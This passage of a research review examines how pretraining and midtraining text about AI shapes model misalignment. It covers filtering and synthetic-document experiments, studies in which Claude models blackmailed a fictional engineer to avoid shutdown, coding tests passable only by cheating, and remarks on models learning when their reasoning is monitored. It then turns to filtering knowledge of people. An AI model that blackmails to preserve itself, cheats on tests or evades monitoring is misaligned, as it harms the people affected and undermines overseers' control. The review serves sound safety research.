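After the same post-training, the model given bad-AI text had a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues compare this with the experiments on toxic forum posts, where a model trained on bad text was easier to correct. But post-training seems to be only part of the explanation, because their records show that this model's misalignment rate had already fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still training on the same proportion of bad-AI text. They have no clear explanation for that drop, and with a single run it could be due to chance.

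Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions only from 45 to 41 per cent. The safety examples used in post-training were mostly about users asking for harmful material, whereas the test is about AIs that deceive people or seek power. The good-AI model got slightly worse, which Tice and colleagues attribute to this mismatch. The effect of pretraining text can therefore survive post-training aimed at other problems.

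More thorough ordinary training may work as well as adding good-AI text. On the same article questions and with the same prompt, the public models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, each with about 7 billion weights, had misalignment rates of 13 and 14 per cent. Their training data did not include the invented documents, but they also differ from the experimental models in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show what made them better.

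### Adding the text late

In other runs, Tice and colleagues added the invented documents only near the end of the unfiltered model's training. One pair of models trained on them during midtraining. Another pair trained on them after midtraining, during an extra billion tokens, half of which were invented text. Both pairs used about 500 million tokens of these documents, a tenth as much as the models that trained on them throughout. The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions. Without any invented documents, the rate was 45 per cent before post-training and 41 per cent after.

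| When the text came | Good-AI text, base | Good-AI text, post-trained | Bad-AI text, base | Bad-AI text, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9 | 12 | 51 | 27 |
| Midtraining only | 6 | 20 | 67 | 47 |
| Extra billion tokens | 1 | 14 | 73 | 47 |

Text added late had the largest effect on the base models, but post-training greatly reduced this effect. Training on good-AI text throughout gave the lowest final rate, though the extra billion tokens came close. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Adding bad-AI text late left the model worse than the baseline even after post-training, so the improvement in the model trained on it from the start is not a general result.

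Tice and colleagues also added stories about good AIs to the midtraining data, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories helped much less than the documents built around the test scenarios. Most of a novel is plot and setting, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from ordinary life to a decision about its own shutdown.

### The cost in general ability

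The post-trained unfiltered model averaged 49 per cent over seven tests of general ability, and the filtered model averaged 48 per cent. Adding good-AI text throughout training lowered the average to 45 per cent, and adding it only late in training lowered it to 47 per cent.

The losses followed no clear pattern. With good-AI text throughout, the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66 to 55 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It fell just as far with bad-AI text. A model that combined good-AI text with the filter still scored 66 per cent on PIQA, but its score on school mathematics fell from 35 to 24 per cent. If good-AI text damaged a particular ability, scores should have fallen on the same tests each time. Variation between training runs seems more likely to have caused much of the loss.

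### How well the experiment supports the hypothesis

The invented documents were written around the article questions, so a model could do well on those questions by learning which choice goes with which scenario. Tice and colleagues reply that good-AI text worked equally well on the textbook questions, for which they had made no documents. That is evidence against simple memorisation. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option style and on many of the same subjects, so the textbook set tests new scenarios more than new kinds of behaviour. Tice and colleagues say the invented documents may have worked better than the stories mainly because they resembled the test.

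The filter removed stories of evil robots, but also technical writing on machine learning, news about AI companies and fiction about other non-human minds. Removing any of these could explain the filtered model's lower misalignment rate. A cleaner test would remove only negative portrayals of AI from one corpus and an equal amount of neutral text about AI from another. Tice and colleagues address this only by saying that they prioritized recall over precision.

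Ignorance alone is unlikely to explain the filtered model's better result, since random choices would give a rate near 50 per cent. But ignorance does seem to have affected its answers on a personality test with questions such as how an AI should respond to a person planning revenge. The filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had little idea how an AI should behave and so answered closer to random.

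A tendency to choose the first option whatever it says could also distort the comparison. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model with this habit scores closer to 50 per cent. The unfiltered model had the strongest such bias. Suppose that it chose by position on a share b of the questions and picked the bad option at a rate m on the rest:

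measured rate = 0.5b + (1 − b)m

For most prompts, the base models chose the first option between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent figure corresponds to b = 0.2. With b at that value and m at 31 per cent, the filtered model's rate, the measured rate would be 35 per cent. Position bias of this size would explain about 4 of the 14 points between the two models on the article questions.

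The filtering result also rests on one run per condition, and the baseline's pretraining came from another project. The evidence that adding text matters is stronger. The model trained on good-AI text throughout and the one trained on bad-AI text throughout both came from new runs, and their rates differed by 42 points. The models given the text late all started from the same pretrained model as the baseline. Random seed differences are unlikely to produce gaps that large.

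Tice and colleagues say they used simple questions because models this small cannot carry out long tasks, and because they preferred to use their computing power on more kinds of training text. To check that the questions measure something real, they gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It chose the bad option less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that a capable model can tell which option is bad, but choosing the good option on a test is still easier than behaving well during real work.

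Two further tests of whether the changes last gave mixed results. After the researchers fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, the misalignment rates stayed about the same. An earlier version of this test, with about 120 million tokens, had largely undone the benefit of post-training for the unfiltered model. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and good-AI text did not reliably prevent this.

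### Larger models at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test of the same documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the good-AI documents, a second copy on as many tokens of the bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, but left out safety training because it might have masked the documents' effect.

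On the original two-option questions, the copy trained on good-AI text did best and the copy trained on bad-AI text did worst, but the differences were smaller than in the original study and mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In five of seven chat tests, these two copies had similar results. The good-AI copy did better on a blackmail scenario, while the bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests in which the model carries out tasks, such as coding problems that can only be passed by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

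In the chat tests, models trained on either kind of text did at least as well as those given no extra text. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more prominent in the model, so that later training corrects the misbehaviour more easily. This would also fit the surprisingly good result for the bad-AI model in the original study. The researchers warn that they tried only one type of document, and perhaps too little of it. They also added the documents after pretraining and filtered nothing, so the experiment does not show what removing ordinary AI text would do to a model of this size.

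Anthropic had more success with different documents. In tests it published in 2025, Claude 4 models and others sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, rather than accidentally rewarding the behaviour, and that the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the name.

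They then trained a model on documents about Claude's "constitution", the written principles for its behaviour, and on stories about AIs that act well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards good answers.

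When Anthropic publicised this work, Euronews (2026) quoted the company as blaming the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this, because adding good text could reduce blackmail whatever caused it. Testing the claim would require pretraining a model without the stories of evil AIs, and no one appears to have published such an experiment on a model of this kind.

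Nobody has isolated why the two companies' results differ. Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behaviour and described a particular character, and its later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used scenarios that mainly show an AI making a choice, then trained the model only to solve problems. Anthropic's stories may have worked better than those of Tice and colleagues because they narrated the AI's reasoning, or because the models were more capable.

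### How easily later training overrides the text

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such training is in models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by the rules of a charter or to save money. After midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, they fine-tuned the largest model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

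The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, to favour saving money. Afterwards the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. A test consisting only of questions about a model's values could miss such a change.

Midtraining also carried over only weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. In the largest model, it raised compliance with those rules from 19 to 53 per cent. The gain shrank when the midtraining documents described AIs following these rules without showing worked examples. Baines and colleagues did one training run for most conditions, and they note that AI companies may use better methods than those published.

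These results make it less likely that ordinary web text about AI strongly affects a finished chatbot where post-training clearly teaches something else. They fit Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, which is that the pretraining text mattered because post-training had left a gap. Developers cannot give examples for every situation, so some gaps will remain, and adding text to fill them may not work reliably.

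### Text about the people who use AI

Articles about AI also describe its users, as customers, students or criminals. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether these descriptions affect how a model treats people. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of 12,358 invented documents that covered the same tasks and settings but gave users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them. They trained three copies on each set, using different random seeds.

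Models trained on accounts of exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. They also behaved differently in a trust game, in which a player can send up to $10 to a partner who may return some of the gain. After seeing a record of ten unfair exchanges, they sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so their behaviour reflected distrust of people and not just caution about losing money.

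Fine-tuning on the bad-AI text from Tice and colleagues did not reproduce this pattern, which suggests that descriptions of users and descriptions of AIs have separate effects. The matched documents show more clearly than a word list can which feature of the text matters. Tice and colleagues' word list would have caught many real articles about AI users, since these often name a chatbot's maker. Some of their filter's effect could therefore come from removing reports of fraud and other misuse by people. But Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned on concentrated text, so such reports could have a much smaller effect when scattered through a pretraining corpus.

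### Should developers remove writing about AI safety?

Some people have concluded that researchers should stop publishing scenarios in which AI goes wrong. The AI Futures Project, which wrote one such scenario, *AI 2027*, argues that this would be a mistake. It thinks post-training influences a model's behavior far more than pretraining does, and it expects that influence to grow. It points out that Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, despite all the fiction about robots.

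That argument is convincing for the situations that post-training covers but weaker for others, as Anthropic's blackmail results suggest. The group's argument that a single text makes little difference is stronger. A 10,000-word essay has roughly 13,000 tokens, and the good-AI model trained on more than 400,000 times that much invented text. But a document about one named model might have more influence than other texts of its length, because a later model could apply the description to itself.

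The AI Futures Project adds that if the effect proves serious, developers can clean their training data, which is far easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about the subject. Turner agrees that the intervention should happen in AI training, and he added a note to his post saying that pessimists about AI should not stop sharing their views. He has also called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

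Removing text about AI systems from the training data has drawbacks. A filter would delete much of what people have written about which AI actions are harmful and why. A model trained without any account of how AIs cheat on tasks might cheat less at first. But if flawed training later rewarded cheating, the model would have less information to help it recognise that its developers did not want it to cheat. It would also be less useful for AI safety research and for explaining the risks of AI to the public or governments.

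Tice and colleagues do not recommend removing all text about AI, partly because adding good examples worked better in their experiments. They suggest keeping most of it, rewriting some accounts of misbehaviour to add context, and deleting only especially harmful material. One candidate for deletion is detailed writing on how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model work out when it is being watched. Deleting this writing is meant to keep the model from learning what it contains, and a lower misalignment rate does not show that the filter achieved this.

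## What knowledge of people and AI survives filtering

Nearly all text involves people, even a recipe or a complaint about a printer, so a model can learn about them from almost any text. No published comparison appears to have measured how much a language model knows about people after text about them has been filtered from its training data. The main experiment that filtered text about AI measured how models behave rather than what they know. Most of the evidence on both subjects therefore comes from experiments with other aims.

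### How scattered knowledge gets past a filter

Missed documents are a particular problem for a subject this common. Suppose that 90 per cent of the documents in a corpus mention people, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of these and deletes nothing else. Out of 1,000 documents, it deletes 891. It leaves nine that mention people and the 100 that never did. The share of documents that mention people has fallen from 90 per cent to 9 in 109, or 8.3 per cent, which is still about 9 per cent of the original density:

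residual share = (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.01 / 0.109 ≈ 0.092

Lowering the residual share to 1 per cent would take a recall of 99.9 per cent.

A filter that removes documents about a subject leaves passing mentions of it in other documents. For example, an installation guide may include a warning that the next user won't know the password. That sentence is about what someone knows, but few classifiers would label the guide as text about people.

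The best-known example of learning from such scraps is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI had removed non-English web pages from the training text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40-gigabyte corpus, some of it in English sentences that quoted a French phrase and explained it. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though badly. OpenAI had no matching model trained without the remaining French, so it is unclear how much of this ability came from that text.

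*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) reports a more controlled test with small versions of PaLM, a Google language model. Removing examples that contained a sentence and its translation, only 0.5 per cent of the training data, made a model with 1 billion weights much worse at translating between widely used languages. The effect was smaller at 8 billion weights. The larger model may have learned more from separate texts in each language. It may also have made better use of the remaining translations, since the researchers aimed to remove only most of them.

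Scattered text also has the advantage of appearing throughout training. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that saw all its translation examples at the start of training completely lost the ability to translate once they ran out. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) found matching sentences at a steady rate throughout a training run, even though nobody had deliberately added any. The rate ranged from 0.24 per cent for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61 per cent for English and Spanish. Stray remarks about people would probably appear just as steadily, so a model would have little chance to forget them.

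Inference from related text is harder to block. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on data with no checks, and the models still ranked the legal replies to a check almost as well as ordinary models did. Similarly, a model could infer something about what people want from prices, when they sleep from timetables, and which mistakes they make from safety warnings. Larger models may also learn more from poor material, as they did from scrambled documents in experiments by Mohri and colleagues.

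Finally, filtered text still contains evidence about people because people wrote it, and no filter can remove this kind of evidence without removing the text. For example, a proof may mention nobody, but its author leaves out easy steps that they think readers can work out alone. Predicting where these steps are missing takes some sense of what readers know.

The same difficulty affects a thought experiment that OpenAI's Sam Altman described in a podcast interview and credited to his former colleague Ilya Sutskever. The question is whether a model trained on text with every mention of consciousness removed would still show something like consciousness. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) cites the interview and suggests WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, as a possible test. Wikipedia has articles on consciousness, grief and religious experience,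 so WikiBERT would be a poor substitute for a model trained on filtered text.

### What a model filtered for AI text still knows

Tice and colleagues meant their filter to remove most discussion of AI but preserve basic knowledge of it. They then measured misalignment rates, personality traits and general abilities. None of these tests covered what a language model is, how developers train one or how to recognise a safety test. Every personality question began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence, a fact that a knowledge test would have to withhold.

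The filtered model may therefore have lost very little knowledge of AI, despite its lower misalignment rate. It may have kept a working knowledge of what AI systems are and lost mainly the stories in which they turn against people. Post-training could then have restored some of what it lost.

Tice and colleagues released their models, so researchers could measure how much knowledge of AI survives filtering without another pretraining run. They could compare the filtered and unfiltered base models' loss on unseen articles about AI, with articles about other software as a control. They could also test the models with cloze questions about the history of AI, training methods and safety testing.

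Knowing about AI systems is also different from describing oneself as one. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the source of such self-descriptions by counting phrases in two sets of post-training data and two pretraining corpora, the Pile, which dates from before chatbots were common, and the more recent Dolma. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example conversations | Preference pairs |
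|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |

The first phrase appears roughly 1,700 times in the example conversations and roughly 700 times in Dolma. Because Dolma is about 4,000 times as large, the phrase is about 9,500 times as dense in the conversations. The few hundred occurrences in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens did not make the model use the phrase habitually.

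Šekrst also tested the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model. During pretraining, 29 per cent of the base model's continuations referred to an AI in the third person. By the end of pretraining, it wrote as an AI in only 1.8 per cent of continuations. The first stage of post-training raised that share to 31 per cent. Most of the base model's first-person statements as an AI followed prompts that set up a story about a chatbot.

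A pretraining filter can therefore remove accounts of AI systems but leave the post-training data, which is the main source of a model's statements that it is an AI. A developer who wanted a model with little knowledge of itself would have to edit that data too. This is a much smaller job than filtering the pretraining text, since the example conversations hold only about 0.65 billion tokens. However, an assistant that never says it is an AI could mislead its users.

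These counts cover exact phrases and miss paraphrases, and this version of Dolma only approximates OLMo 2's training data. Newer web corpora probably contain many more chatbot transcripts. A test that leaves out the markers that divide a chat into turns could also underestimate the model's knowledge of itself. The finished assistant wrote as an AI in 34 per cent of continuations with the markers and 5 per cent without them.

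### Models trained on old text

Filtering text by publication year removes modern AI more thoroughly than a word list can. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of compute on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages. According to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*), the twin is meant for controlled comparison.

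The two models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy, but talkie-1930 did worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. Scanning errors may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models learned 30 per cent as efficiently from machine-scanned books as from human transcriptions of the same books, and 70 per cent as efficiently after simple cleaning of the scanned text. The two models' training texts therefore differ in quality and subject matter as well as date.

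Even a date cut-off lets some later knowledge through. An earlier version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and talkie-1930 also learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues list misdated documents and modern introductions or footnotes in old books among the possible causes. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840, reports that later editors' notes remained in the model's corpus. Such introductions and notes are small parts of documents that otherwise belong in the corpus, so deleting whole documents to remove them would waste usable text.

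The model could also use information it was given after training. When the prompt contained examples of Python, talkie-1930 solved a few programming problems, although electronic computers did not exist in 1930. In one case, it changed a plus sign to a minus to turn a function that shifts letters forward by five places into one that shifts them back. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and models trained on old text remained far behind modern ones. But the models trained on old text improved slowly with scale, which suggests that a larger filtered model may need less help with a subject missing from its training text.

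Old text also contains stories about artificial beings. *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818, and the play that introduced the word "robot", in which the robots revolt, appeared in 1920. Running the misalignment questions on talkie-1930 and its twin would show how a model behaves when it is trained on these stories but no modern writing on AI. It would be better to test the base models, because Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge and converse with the chat version, which reintroduces modern habits.

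Comparing models trained on text up to different years could show when they start to know about modern AI. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on old text, describes a series of twelve small English models with cut-offs between 2011 and 2022. Text on other subjects also changes from year to year, so researchers would have to compare gains in knowledge of AI with gains on unrelated subjects.

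Old text is a much weaker test of knowledge of people, because novels, letters and trial records are full of people. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on HellaSwag, where many scenes involve people and guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Date of training text | Weights | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 25.9% |
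| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.29 billion | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 36.1% |
| talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.55 billion | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9% |

These models differ in size, amount of text and scanning quality, so the table cannot show how much the date matters. Only talkie-1930 appears to have a matched counterpart, and Levine and colleagues report averages over groups of tests, not a separate score for social reasoning.

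### Taking out social text, or almost everything else

Magnusson and colleagues come closest to a matched test of removing social text, since one of their corpora is Dolma without its Reddit posts. Their tests include SocialIQA, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Their released models could be used to compare what models learn with and without Reddit posts, though that was not the purpose of the study.

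A small gap would not show that social knowledge is hard to remove, though, because books and web pages still describe people at length. Reddit also supplied only 2.9 per cent of the tokens in an earlier version of the corpus (89 billion of 3,059 billion), according to *Dolma* (2024). The whole-source experiments that removed social media from the Pile have the same weakness.

Training only on code or mathematics would remove far more. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) reports that a model trained mainly on code did worse on HellaSwag and the pronoun test WinoGrande than a later version that started from a general language model. The two models also had different training histories, so this is not a matched comparison. Even code contains comments, error messages and variable names that refer to users and customers.

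*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) compares better-matched pairs of models, but the second model in each pair is the first trained further on extra code or mathematics, with nothing removed from its earlier training. The test also measures the ability to track changes to objects through a passage, which doesn't require understanding people.

Simple children's stories have the opposite problem, because they leave out most facts about the world but are full of characters who want, fear and misunderstand things. Training a model only on such stories could show how little text a model needs to learn social reasoning, but not what knowledge survives when people are removed from the text.

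### Telling social knowledge from general reasoning

Researchers often test social reasoning with false-belief stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look. A correct answer seems to require the idea that Sally can be wrong.

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model that track a mismatch between any representation and the present state of the world. The same heads matter when a photograph shows an object where it used to be. A filtered model could therefore pass a false-belief test partly through this general mechanism. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether Qwen2.5 also uses something specific to beliefs.

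False-photograph questions are a good control, and so are true-belief stories, in which Sally watches the marble move. A model that always names the first location passes the false-belief version but fails the true-belief one. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo 2's scores on the two versions diverged during pretraining, using questions confirmed to be absent from its training data.

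A small model may fail these stories even when trained on unfiltered text. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character knows.

### An experiment on knowledge of people

A direct test could start from a pool of at least 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code. Researchers would train 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens each, drawn from six versions of the pool.

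| Version | Text about people |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | All of it |
| No minds | No documents that describe what anyone thinks, wants or feels |
| No people, strict | 1 per cent of the original density of documents that mention a person |
| No people, medium | 10 per cent of the original density |
| No people, weak | 30 per cent of the original density |
| Matched style | Documents that mention people, chosen to resemble the strict version in source, subject and length |

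Because the strict filter would keep about a tenth of the pool, the pool has to be ten times the size of the training set so that no model has to repeat text. The unfiltered model would train on a random sample of the same size, so it would also serve as the random-removal control.

Text that mentions nobody is mostly specifications, code, tables and science, so a model trained on it might fail a story question because it has hardly ever read a story. The matched-style version tests for this. If that model also fails, a lack of stories is a likelier explanation than a lack of text about people. Comparing models at equal loss on text without people, as Marosi and Antal did with background loss, would also help separate social knowledge from general ability.

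The tests should include:

- loss on the words in unseen stories that state a character's belief, wish or feeling
- newly written false-belief stories, with true-belief and false-photograph versions, both as questions and as sentences to complete
- SocialIQA, alongside PIQA for everyday physical reasoning
- the amount of fine-tuning on stories that each model needs to match the unfiltered model

The strictly filtered model may score low on the stories because it does not know what "thinks" means. To test for this, researchers could fine-tune it on a true and a false rule, as in the chess experiments. They would train one copy on stories in which characters look for an object where they last saw it, and another on stories in which characters always look somewhere else. If the model learned the true rule much faster, it probably already had some knowledge of how people behave.

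Comparing the three densities would help show whether the model learned from documents the filter missed or inferred the knowledge from other text. If scores fell steadily towards chance as the density approached zero, the missed documents would account for most of the surviving knowledge. If scores levelled off well above chance, the model must have learned from text that mentions nobody. If the no-minds model scored lower on false beliefs but not on false photographs, that would suggest that models learn about false beliefs from descriptions of thoughts and feelings.

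The experiment would need 12 runs, with one on each version and two more seeds for the unfiltered, strict and matched-style versions. At the speed of the Deep Ignorance training, each run would take about 4,000 chip-hours, for a total of 48,000, about as much as pretraining three of those models. Labelling the pool would add to this. The researchers should first check that the unfiltered model beats chance on the false-belief stories, and train all the models for longer if it doesn't.

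Even the strict version would consist of text that people wrote. Removing human influence would mean training on material such as sensor readings, and a model trained only on those could not read the questions.
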